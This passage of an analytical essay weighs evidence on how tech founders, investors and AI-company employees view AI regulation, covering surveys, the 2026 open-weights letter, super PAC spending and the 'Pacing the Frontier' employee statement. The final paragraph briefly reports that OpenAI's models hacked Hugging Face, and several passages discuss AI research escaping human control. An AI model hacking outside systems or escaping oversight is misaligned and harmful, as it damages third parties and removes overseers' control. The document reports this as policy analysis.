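However, much of the founders' hostility to regulation concerned labor. Three of the seven questions in the index were about firing workers, the rights of gig workers, and Uber. The survey also asked whether government regulation of business does more harm than good, on a scale from 1 to 4. Founders averaged 2.61, nearly the same as Democrats in the public (2.58) but far above Democratic donors (1.67). Whether founders look extreme on this general question therefore depends on which Democrats they are compared with.

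It is also possible to dislike tight regulation in general and still want more rules for a particular technology. Respondents said whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in six areas, three of which were technological: drones, self-driving cars and Internet data. Broockman and colleagues turned the answers into a score from 0 for "increase" to 1 for "decrease". The Democratic groups averaged 0.200 for the other three areas, which were finance, health insurance, and oil and gas. In the team's regression, being a founder adds 0.083, asking about technology adds 0.053, and the combination of the two adds another 0.012. The founders' average for the technology areas is therefore

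0.200 + 0.083 + 0.053 + 0.012 = 0.348

"Stay the same" scores 0.5, so an average of 0.348 means that more founders wanted these rules to increase than to decrease, by 1 − 2 × 0.348, or about 30 percentage points. Founders wanted less regulation of new technology than Democrats did, but on average they still wanted more than there was.

That average covers three different things, and worries about Internet data could account for most of it. An earlier poll, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Entrepreneur Survey on Regulatory Threats to Emerging Technologies* (2017), also sampled founders from Crunchbase. It found that 73% wanted the government to err on the side of innovation with self-driving cars, and that a large majority wanted easier rules for drones. Two advocacy groups sponsored the poll and it reports no sample size, so it deserves less weight. But Ferenstein worked on both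 surveys, and the results for cars and drones are a good reason not to rely too heavily on the average of 0.348.

The same poll suggests that founders mind disclosure rules less than bans. About 65% thought independent contracting was good for workers, and this rose to 80% when the question specified that companies would help workers understand their likely pay and risks. The founders were divided about whether the government should be able to restrict or ban certain technologies. If they feel the same way about AI, they should resist transparency duties much less than licensing. This evidence is indirect, though, because each question paired disclosure with an activity that most founders already wanted to allow. The answers don't show whether founders would choose a disclosure rule over no rule.

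Neither survey included investors or questions about anything like today's frontier models. Broockman and colleagues took founders' names from a 2013 list, which predates OpenAI and Anthropic. They trace the founders' hostility to regulation partly to a general trust in markets, and if they are right, that hostility has probably outlasted the 2017 arguments about Uber and drones. But a founder who trusts markets to set taxi fares could easily doubt that they would prevent a biological attack, and founders weren't asked about that in 2017.

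### The case for startups

*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) is the best-known statement of the investors' case. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz both started technology companies before they founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so they know the business as founders and as investors. They call bad government policy the "#1 threat" to startups.

Andreessen and Horowitz begin with how weak a startup is. It has a new idea and few commitments, but its established competitors have the brand, the customers and the money. Those competitors were once startups too, and after winning a market they try to keep others out. One way is regulatory capture, in which they use their political influence to get rules that newcomers can't meet. Andreessen and Horowitz argue that this has produced government-protected monopolies and cartels in one market after another, followed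 by stagnation. They point out that US productivity growth is lower today than before the 1970s, despite the computer and the Internet. That is weak evidence about regulation, because slow productivity growth has many possible causes.

The argument is stronger when it is about the cost of compliance. Much of that cost is about the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose a rule on testing and reporting costs any AI developer $2 million a year in staff, lawyers and auditors. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on compliance, while a startup that spends $10 million a year would lose a fifth of its budget. Waiting is also more expensive for startups. A six-month review is a nuisance to a large company, but a startup with enough cash for 18 months would spend a third of it before it could sell anything. If several states write their own rules, the startup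 has to pay for legal advice on all of them.

Regulatory capture can happen without bad intentions. Regulators need technical advice, and the largest companies have the most experts to send. Those experts will naturally describe the tests their companies already run, which may then become the legal standard. The harm is also hard to see, because when a rule keeps a startup from being founded, no company exists to complain to Congress.

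The strength of this argument depends on which companies a rule covers. California's S.B. 53, for example, applies only to developers that train models with enormous amounts of computing power, so it costs most startups nothing directly. Startups can reasonably worry that legislators will lower the threshold later, but that is an objection to a future law. Licensing and liability rules without a threshold could hurt startups much more. The argument is probably strongest against limits on open-weight models. Exempting small companies from those limits wouldn't help them, because the limits would still apply to the larger developers whose models they download.

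### The open-weights letter

That is also the policy that the most companies have taken a public position on. Microsoft published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" on July 24, 2026, and Jensen Huang, the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, promoted it in his first post on X. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, the letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, although it doesn't mention China. It had 235 signatories when Willison wrote about it on August 2, including Nvidia, Amazon and the startup investor Y Combinator. Microsoft counted more than 270 a day later. ARK Invest, Emergence Capital and several other investment firms also signed.

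The signatories ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid both "premature restrictions on open models" and broad restrictions on distillation. Distillation means using one model's outputs to train or improve another, and it lets a small developer benefit from work that a large one paid for. The signatories accept that companies have legitimate complaints about unlawful copying, but they want these handled through targeted legal remedies.

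They also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", partly because modified copies are hard to trace. They respond that defenders of computer systems need models as capable as the attackers' models. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Their argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix their own weaknesses. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a better model doesn't help a hospital nearly as quickly as it could help an attacker.

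OpenAI's and Google's absence from the letter's first 25 signatories was weaker evidence of their position than it seemed. None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing and would gain most from a crackdown. Andreessen and Horowitz would predict their absence from the argument about capture. But OpenAI and Google signed within about ten days of the letter's release. They may have changed their minds, or they may have decided that signing a non-binding letter was an easy way to look open.

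Anthropic still had not signed the letter by August 3. Its position may be closer to the letter's than the missing signature suggests, since the company says it has never called for a ban on open-weight models. The clearest conflict is over distillation. Willison quotes Anthropic's call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Both sides have money at stake, since distillation gives startups cheaper models and costs Anthropic some of the advantage it paid for.

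The chipmakers and cloud companies on the list also have an interest, because every company that runs its own copy of a free model needs hardware to run it on. Fortune (2026) noted that China's president, Xi Jinping, was making a similar case for openness at the time, which makes it harder to present open weights as an American cause.

The letter is good evidence that many technology companies and some prominent investors oppose restrictions on open-weight models, but it shows very little about their views on other AI policies. A company could sign it and also support incident reporting, whistleblower protection or independent audits of the largest developers. The signatories also request public computing power and datasets, which would cost the government money, so they aren't asking the government to stay out of AI altogether.

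### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 congressional elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the larger one, Leading the Future, as wanting light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

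Sledge (2026) analyzed federal election records for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found that Amodei had given Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of it goes to elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cites. Far more of it went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District than to any other contest. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. Stan's figures are slightly higher, with about $15 million from Public First supporting Bores and more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future opposing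 him. Bores lost even though the side that wanted more regulation outspent its opponents by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was at most a narrow success for Leading the Future.

Both networks spent less after the primaries, and Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the same analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and had $34 million left in cash. Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans supported by either network in the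 closest races also lost.

A network can easily inflate its win rate by backing favorites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines the record of Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry that served as a model for the AI groups. A spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92%. White found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI groups together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. Crypto groups accounted for most of the spending, so this figure is a poor guide to the AI groups' own record.

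The same caution applies to the other side. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #85* that Tomorrow Together, a political action committee that backs candidates who favor rules for AI and data centers, won all six races in which it spent money. But six races are very few, and Democrats did well generally that year. Hiscott and Hendrycks think it is unclear how much AI affected the results for Congress.

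Donations are better evidence of what founders and investors want than election results, which mostly measure what voters think. Andreessen and Horowitz wrote in 2024 that they would support or oppose politicians based only on their positions on startups, regardless of party or other views. If that is true, their $50 million is clearer evidence of their views on technology policy than most political donations would be. It is still hard to tell which policy they wanted, because Leading the Future combines two demands. A donor who mainly wanted to avoid conflicting state laws would give to the same group as one who wanted almost no rules.

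The donor list also fits badly with the idea of Little Tech against the giants. The president of OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies, gave to the same network as the leading investors in startups. This suggests that OpenAI's leaders and the startups' investors want much the same thing, at least on overriding state laws. It doesn't refute the argument about capture, since large companies can oppose some rules and try to shape others.

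### Founders who ask for rules

Founders asked for regulation before frontier models were a concern. The Foundation for American Innovation's poll mentions Brian Chesky, a founder of Airbnb, who wanted rules for short-term rentals that would help customers make safe choices without protecting hotels. Amodei is the most prominent example in AI. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that AI is moving much faster than the governments that are supposed to oversee it.

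A legislative framework came out with the essay. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers test their models, publish a summary of the results and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. As Anthropic acknowledges, California and New York already require this. The proposal adds requirements for regular reports on a developer's overall level of risk and for at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator requirement is more interesting because Anthropic is asking for the kind of rule that industry resistance kept out of both states' laws.

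Both Anthropic and Leading the Future want federal law to override some state laws, but they disagree about how many. Anthropic says the override should be "surgical" and cover only the safety functions that the federal law deals with, which would leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection. Counting "supports federal preemption" as a single position would put the two on the same side.

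Amodei went further in September 2026, when he proposed a plan to slow the advance of AI capabilities. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which critics called weak. Amodei may be asking for strict rules in public while his company works for mild ones, or Anthropic may have written what it thought would pass. A bill has to attract votes in Congress, whereas an essay can describe what its writer would ideally like. We can't tell from the bill's text alone which explanation is right.

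People who suspect Anthropic of regulatory capture argue instead that strict rules would suit a company that already does most of what they require. This is a fair reason to discount its support for testing and transparency. But this argument conflicts with the complaint that the draft was weak, because a weak law would do little to keep competitors out. The suspicion is more plausible for distillation, because the restriction Anthropic wants would directly protect its products. Its support for slowing down is harder to explain by self-interest, unless it expects a slowdown to hold back its rivals more.

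Some investors also accept rules, though milder ones. The firms that signed the open-weights letter endorsed protections against "real and demonstrated harms", along with targeted legal action against unlawful copying. Even Leading the Future asks for a national rulebook. For investors, the dispute is mostly about how strict the rules should be, whether they should apply before anyone has been harmed, and whether states should be able to write their own. Investors' commercial interests also differ. An investor with a large stake in a company that already pays for outside testing would lose little from a law requiring its competitors to do the same.

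### Loud voices and mixed signals

An open letter has no response rate, so its signers are harder to interpret than survey respondents. When 84% of the founders in a survey sample don't answer, researchers can at least work out how different their views would have to be to change the result. Nobody can do this for the open-weights letter, because there is no list of the companies that saw it and chose not to sign. Donations are also hard to generalize from. People who give $25 million to a super PAC are unusually rich and feel unusually strongly, while thousands of founders gave nothing and wrote nothing. Those founders may agree with Andreessen, or they may have no opinion about AI law because they are busy running, for example, a payroll software company.

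Political donations probably make founders and investors look more divided and more extreme than they are. Someone who accepts transparency rules for the largest developers but opposes licensing has little reason to fund either Leading the Future or Public First. The 2017 survey found similarly mixed views. Most founders wanted to tax the wealthy and also opposed tight regulation, a combination that most donors in either party did not share.

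A company's position can also differ from its leaders' positions. OpenAI, for example, called in 2023 for licenses for the most powerful models. Two years later its president became one of the main donors to a network that wants light regulation. Stan reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Altman was commenting on whether the spending worked, so his remark doesn't show that he disagreed with its aims. The 2023 proposal, the donations and Altman's remark would each give a different answer about what "OpenAI" wants.

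News reports often blur the distinction between a company's political spending and that of its executives and investors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs "backed by OpenAI" that aim to block state rules and punish the legislators who propose them. Sledge's analysis of the filings attributes the money to OpenAI's president and investors in the company. A personal donation from a company's president is good evidence of what he wants, but only indirect evidence of what the company would do with its own money. Even when a company and its chief executive share the same aims, they may spend differently. Anthropic barred its gift from being used on elections, while its chief executive gave to a network that spends on them.

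Election filings are more reliable than speeches but incomplete. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group believes this broke federal disclosure rules. Lobbying is even harder to follow, because a company can support a bill in public while asking in private meetings for its strictest parts to be removed.

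## How to read employee letters as evidence

Neither of the two letters from AI company employees that people often cite as evidence shows that technical staff want more regulation than their bosses do. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees asked AI companies to let staff speak openly about risks. That letter came out of a real conflict between staff and management, but the conflict was over secrecy. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees asked the US government to help prepare ways of slowing AI development. This is one of the biggest questions in AI policy, but OpenAI and Anthropic, whose employees supplied most of the signatures, both endorsed the request.

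### Four questions for any letter

An employee letter is easier to interpret than the open-weights letter, because one can at least estimate how many people could have signed it. It is still harder to interpret than a survey, since people can only sign or stay silent. They can't answer "no" or "only the second half". Four questions help:

- What exactly do the signers request, and from whom? The answer is usually in one or two sentences, and the rest is argument that signers may accept only loosely. Employees who ask their own company to change are probably in dispute with it, but employees who ask a government to act may have the company's full support.
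- How many people could have signed? A hundred signatures from a company of 200 people mean something very different from a hundred at a company of 100,000.
- Which signers still work there, and which gave their names? Former employees have less to lose. They are also a poor sample of the staff, because some of them left over the very issue they are writing about.
- What did signing cost? A signature that could end a career is good evidence of strong feeling. But a high cost also keeps people from signing, so a short list on a risky letter may have more support behind it than a long list on a safe one.

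The same questions apply to the staff letters on military contracts, California's S.B. 1047 and OpenAI's leadership.

### Thirteen people who wanted permission to speak

The signers of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated June 4, 2024, addressed AI companies and not governments. They argued that the companies know a great deal about the abilities of their systems, the quality of their safeguards and the level of risk that nobody outside can find out. The companies had only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. As long as governments can't oversee the companies effectively, the signers wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but broad confidentiality agreements keep employees quiet. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

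- A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, and will not punish critics by holding back money they have already earned.
- It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization.
- It will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
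- It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The request about confidential information is the boldest. The signers wanted employees to stay free to go public until an adequate anonymous process existed. Once it did, they accepted that employees should use it first.

The letter's four principles wouldn't make a company test a model, publish a safety plan or apply for a license. The signers complained that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, so most of them would probably welcome more of it. But someone who opposes nearly all AI regulation could sign the same principles because they believe in free speech at work. The closest policy is whistleblower protection, and even there the signers asked for voluntary commitments instead of a law. Counting the letter as support for a general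 system of AI regulation adds a request the signers didn't make.

Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI and the other two at Google DeepMind, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported. Four of the five current employees were anonymous:

| | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1 (Google DeepMind) | 4 (OpenAI) |
| Former employees | 6 (5 OpenAI, 1 Google DeepMind) | 2 (OpenAI) |

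The exception was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, while most of the former employees gave their names. We would expect this if OpenAI's staff were afraid of their employer, but four people are too few to prove it. They are also far too few to show what OpenAI's staff in general thought, since the company had more than a thousand employees by then. Three well-known computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter, which gave it prestige but is not evidence of what employees thought.

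Platformer complained that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. If the signers were right about the confidentiality agreements, they could hardly have given many. The letter is good evidence that some employees felt unable to speak, but without more details, readers couldn't judge whether the dangers they had in mind were serious.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The request about criticism was a response to a practice at OpenAI that had come to light a few weeks earlier. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. People who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a named signer of the 2024 letter, refused. He said the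 equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal is much better evidence of conviction than his signature on the letter, because he had much less to lose by signing.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Within days the company began releasing former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, so it had already conceded the most specific grievance when the letter appeared. In reply to the letter, OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to an anonymous hotline for employees and a new safety committee of its board. The reply didn't commit the company to the signers' other requests, such as a channel to an independent organization or protection for people who go public.

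### The whistleblower laws that followed

The signers also complained that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. Legislators have since extended protection to some of these risks.

California went furthest toward protecting people who report a danger that isn't illegal. Under S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, developers of frontier models may not punish employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. However, the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on older, more general law. S.B. 53 protects reports to the state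 attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can act on them, but not reports to a newspaper.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with supporters from both parties. It would protect employees of AI companies who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or substantial dangers, and it would stop companies from using contracts to remove that protection. The Great American AI Act, drafted in 2026, also included whistleblower protection, which suggests that Congress had not yet settled the matter.

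Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive from 2019 has covered reports of AI Act violations. The directive protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act on their report or if the danger to the public is imminent. That is close to what the signers wanted for confidential information. But the directive covers only reports of breaches of the law, and it mainly helps people who work in Europe.

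All three protect reports to an authority better than they protect open criticism, so they grant a narrower freedom than the signers requested. They are also very different from licensing or liability rules, and a legislator could vote for all of these protections while opposing every other rule on AI.

### A request to prepare

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 "request that the U.S. government support an international effort" to create the technical and institutional means "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The phrase "automated AI development" limits the request to AI systems that do AI research, which the employees warn could improve faster than people can understand or control them. The signers also say that society "may need the option to buy time", and that no company or country will want to slow down alone.

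The signers asked for the ability to slow AI development later, but many reports didn't distinguish this from asking for a slowdown now. Gold wrote for CNN that top staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development. Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) made the same mistake in its headline. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". A person who opposes any slowdown today could still sign the statement in case one is needed later.

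The request also leaves out nearly all the details of policy. It doesn't mention licenses, liability, open-weight models or state laws, and it doesn't say who would decide when to slow down or how anyone would check that a rival had done so. The signers' own comments show how many different views fit under it, including these from OpenAI employees:

- Leo Gao wants companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown and thinks survival depends on it.
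- Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development.
- Dean Ball doesn't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary, but thinks that having no plan for it would be negligent.
- Vie McCoy opposes stopping, and promised followers who want faster progress to fight any permanent pause.
- Jason Wolfe would start with stronger transparency rules at home.

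John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. These six people would give quite different answers to a survey with separate questions on pausing, transparency and federal power, but they all count the same as signers.

Only about one signer in 15 left a comment, and people who comment probably feel more strongly than those who only sign. The comments help show the range of opinions behind the statement, but can't show how common each one is.

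### Who signed, and out of how many

The statement had 1,134 signatures on July 28, the day it came out. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported more than 1,290, and the newsletter SmarterX more than 1,300. The total eventually reached 1,386.

By akrolsmir's count, Anthropic employees supplied 533 of the first 1,134 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI employees 330, Google employees 191 and Meta employees 62. Most of the remaining 18 came from smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. Anthropic accounted for 47% of the signatures, though it is much smaller than Google or Meta. Zvi noted that SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, was conspicuously missing.

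Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, worked out signing rates that evening, and Zvi published them:

| Company | Signing rate | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

These are the best figures available, but they are rough. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which can also count mentions in comments. This probably matters little, because his counts are between 8 and 20 higher than akrolsmir's from the same day, and even if all the extras were errors, no rate would change by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

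The LinkedIn numbers are a bigger problem. They depend on what people write in their profiles, so they can include contractors and people who have left, and they omit employees without a profile. They may also be out of date at companies that hire as quickly as Anthropic and OpenAI. These errors make it hard to tell whether the true rates are higher or lower.

Google's rate has a more specific fault, because its two numbers appear to cover different groups. The 199 signatures come from anyone at Google, including a security officer who works with media and entertainment customers of its cloud business. The 10,219 employees appear to be only those of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, and Zvi read the figure the same way. Google's parent company has more than 180,000 employees, so the signing rate for the whole company would be about 0.1%. The rate for Google DeepMind alone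 is at most 1.9% on these numbers, and would be about 1% if half of the Google signers worked elsewhere in the company. Most of the signers listed their employer only as "Google", so the list doesn't show how many work at Google DeepMind.

These rates cover all employees, not just technical staff. The signers include a content producer at Meta, a labor economist at OpenAI, recruiters and salespeople, and the LinkedIn totals include everyone from lawyers to office managers. Many signers gave no job title. If half of Anthropic's employees and 80% of its signers were technical, about 437 of 2,784 technical staff would have signed, or 16%. If signers had the same mix of jobs as the company, the rate for technical staff would remain 9.8%. That difference would matter a lot in a comparison between technical staff and founders.

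### What the other 96% think

If 4% of employees signed, the other 96% didn't necessarily disagree. Some hadn't heard of the statement on the day it came out. Some agreed with it but don't sign petitions, didn't want their name on a political statement, or assumed that a thousand signatures were enough. Others thought it was too weak. The total grew by 252, or 22%, after the first day, so many early non-signers were not opponents.

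The signing rate is weak evidence of what most employees think, as the formula used earlier for surveys shows. If every signer supports the statement and 4.2% of employees signed, most employees support it as long as at least 48% of the non-signers do. At Anthropic, where 9.8% signed, the threshold is 45%. Without a letter, it would be 50%. Someone who thought before the letter that 30% of OpenAI's staff favored pacing therefore has little reason to change that estimate much.

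Employee letters also differ from surveys in that they record only support. When 17% of researchers answer a survey, some of them answer "no", so the proportion gives a rough idea of opinion among people who respond. The number of signatures on a letter is best read as a minimum count of supporters. Well over a thousand people at competing companies supported this request, but the signatures can't show whether they were a small minority or part of a large majority.

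Differences in signing rates between companies are also hard to interpret, because the rates alone don't show what caused them. Anthropic's rate was about three times OpenAI's and five times Google's. Its staff may worry more about automated AI research, which would be unsurprising since its founders set the company up with a focus on safety. But they may also have found it easier to sign because the chief executive, the chief science officer and several other co-founders did. People at smaller companies may also have been more likely to hear about the statement from a colleague.

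### A letter that management supported

Anthropic had taken much the same position before its employees did. According to Axios, on June 4 it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It then endorsed the employees' statement, saying its own research had pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI also endorsed the statement and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

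Altman's remark weakens the statement as evidence of what staff think independently of their employers. If a company helps write a letter, the request will probably be one the company can accept. Employees might have preferred a stronger or different request, but a letter that management helped shape can't show this. Management's support also helps explain why only about a quarter of the first signers were anonymous, compared with four of the five current employees who signed the 2024 letter. Nanda and Daniel Ziegler signed both by name. Ziegler was listed as a former OpenAI employee in 2024 and as a member of Anthropic's technical staff in 2026.

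Meta is the best candidate for a split between researchers and founder. On the day Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement, its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, accused rival AI companies of talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. He also said controlling AI tightly would mean abandoning American values. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes his alternative of putting "personal superintelligence" in as many hands as possible so that a few companies and governments can't control the future. A Meta employee who signed that day differed from Zuckerberg at least in tone.

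The evidence of a split at Meta is thin. Zuckerberg attacked pessimism and centralized control, but someone could dislike both and still want a way to slow automated AI research in an emergency. Meta's 62 early signers are also a tiny fraction of its tens of thousands of employees, and they include vice presidents and directors as well as engineers. To find out whether AI companies' staff and founders disagree about pacing, a proper survey of Meta's technical staff would be much more useful than another thousand signatures from Anthropic.

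The employees who signed had asked only for tools, but by September 2026 several chief executives had gone further. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued against a slowdown two days earlier.

Amodei still opposes a pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a second essay, from November 30, in which he calls one "both infeasible and undesirable". But the essay also proposes principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them, including outside audits, evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. This program is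 far more detailed and demanding than the one the employees signed in July. Anyone comparing only these two texts would have to conclude that Anthropic's founder wants more regulation than the staff do, which would be just as unjustified as the usual conclusion.

### Too mild, or a power grab

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects advanced AI to destroy humanity unless people stop building it, went through the statement clause by clause in comments that Zvi reprinted. He liked the admission that AI research might accelerate out of control and thought the final request was decent, but he called the statement as a whole "softpedaling". It begins by saying that a dramatically better future is "not guaranteed", while by his account experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilization is 2–20% or over 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed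 like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

He also objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or the replacement of humanity, and that neither security measures nor oversight would help much against machines that improve themselves. He would have preferred a plain statement that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research gets out of control.

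Zvi agreed with much of this but defended the wording, because "stop" would have lost many signatures. He thinks the statement says about as much as it could without losing important signers. He is probably right, but *Pacing the Frontier* was therefore a better way to influence Washington than to measure opinion. When organizers soften a request until a thousand people will sign it, the number of signatures partly reflects how much they softened it. A harsher statement with 200 signatures could have shown more about what those 200 people believed.

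Lifland's criticism of Amodei is similar to Soares's criticism of the statement. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. They doubt a US-only slowdown would allow enough time, because they think safety will take many years and the US lead over China is much shorter. On this point, the employees' request for an international effort is closer to the AI Futures Project's view than Amodei's second essay is.

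Critics from the other side objected to the international part. Zvi reports that many people described any groundwork for a deal between countries as a step toward "international tyranny". The fear has some basis, since a body able to slow AI everywhere would need to know what is happening in every large data center and could misuse that power. But the signers hadn't proposed such a body, and a verification system between two governments could be much more limited. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted by The Next Web, raised a more practical objection, asking why China would wait if American companies pace themselves. The signers would presumably answer that this is why they want an international effort. It's unclear whether China would join one, and their statement contains no evidence on this.

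### How investors responded

The investors who responded by name mostly thought the companies were acting in bad faith. Steven Sinofsky wrote that the signers' companies "could just stop". The Next Web identifies him only as a former Microsoft executive, but he is also a board partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to a16z's *Steven Sinofsky*. His reaction was predictable, because the day before the statement came out, the firm published *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a conversation in which he argues that governments are rushing to regulate a technology they don't yet understand, and that existing laws may already deal with many of the risks.

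Four more investors discussed the statement on their podcast three days after it appeared, in All-In's *Chip Stocks Crash, $20B Fund Margin Called, Frontier Labs* (2026). David Sacks was the most detailed. He isn't only an investor: Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes him as a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers who had given up the title of AI czar but kept his influence. Sacks called the statement performative and suggested five motives for it:

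- It lets people in Silicon Valley display their virtue.
- If something terrible happens, the companies can say that they wanted to stop.
- It creates the alarm that Amodei needs to get a powerful AI regulator, which Sacks regards as regulatory capture.
- Many elite engineers sincerely believe that AI will soon improve itself, and OpenAI might have lost some of them if it hadn't followed Anthropic.
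- OpenAI and Anthropic already dominate the market and want it to look more competitive than it is.

Sacks thinks the companies are posturing, but he accepts that some of their technical staff are sincere. This is his most interesting point for this subject because he is a critic with no reason to flatter the engineers. However, he offered no evidence that anyone had threatened to leave OpenAI, so his claim about them is still a guess.

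Sacks also asked whether the two companies had told potential shareholders, in the documents they file before selling shares to the public, that they planned to slow down. He was sure they hadn't. This would be a good test if the companies had promised to slow down alone, because a company can be sued for misleading investors, and a warning in those documents would hurt it more than an endorsement on social media. But the employees and companies had asked for tools to control everyone's pace. A company could support that and, without contradicting itself, still plan to go as fast as its competitors until such tools exist.

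The same reply works against Sinofsky, and against Jason Calacanis, who compared the companies to a driver at 120 miles an hour who could slow to 80. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff while its rivals keep advancing the frontier. If they all slow down together, none falls behind the others. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting. However, a sincere company and an insincere one would both call for a joint slowdown and keep going in the meantime, so we can't tell from their failure to stop whether they are sincere.

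Expensive steps that a company takes on its own are better evidence. After its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in August. OpenAI had a strong interest in fixing its security, so the pause doesn't prove that it would accept a longer slowdown, but it is hard to describe two weeks of paused training as purely performative.

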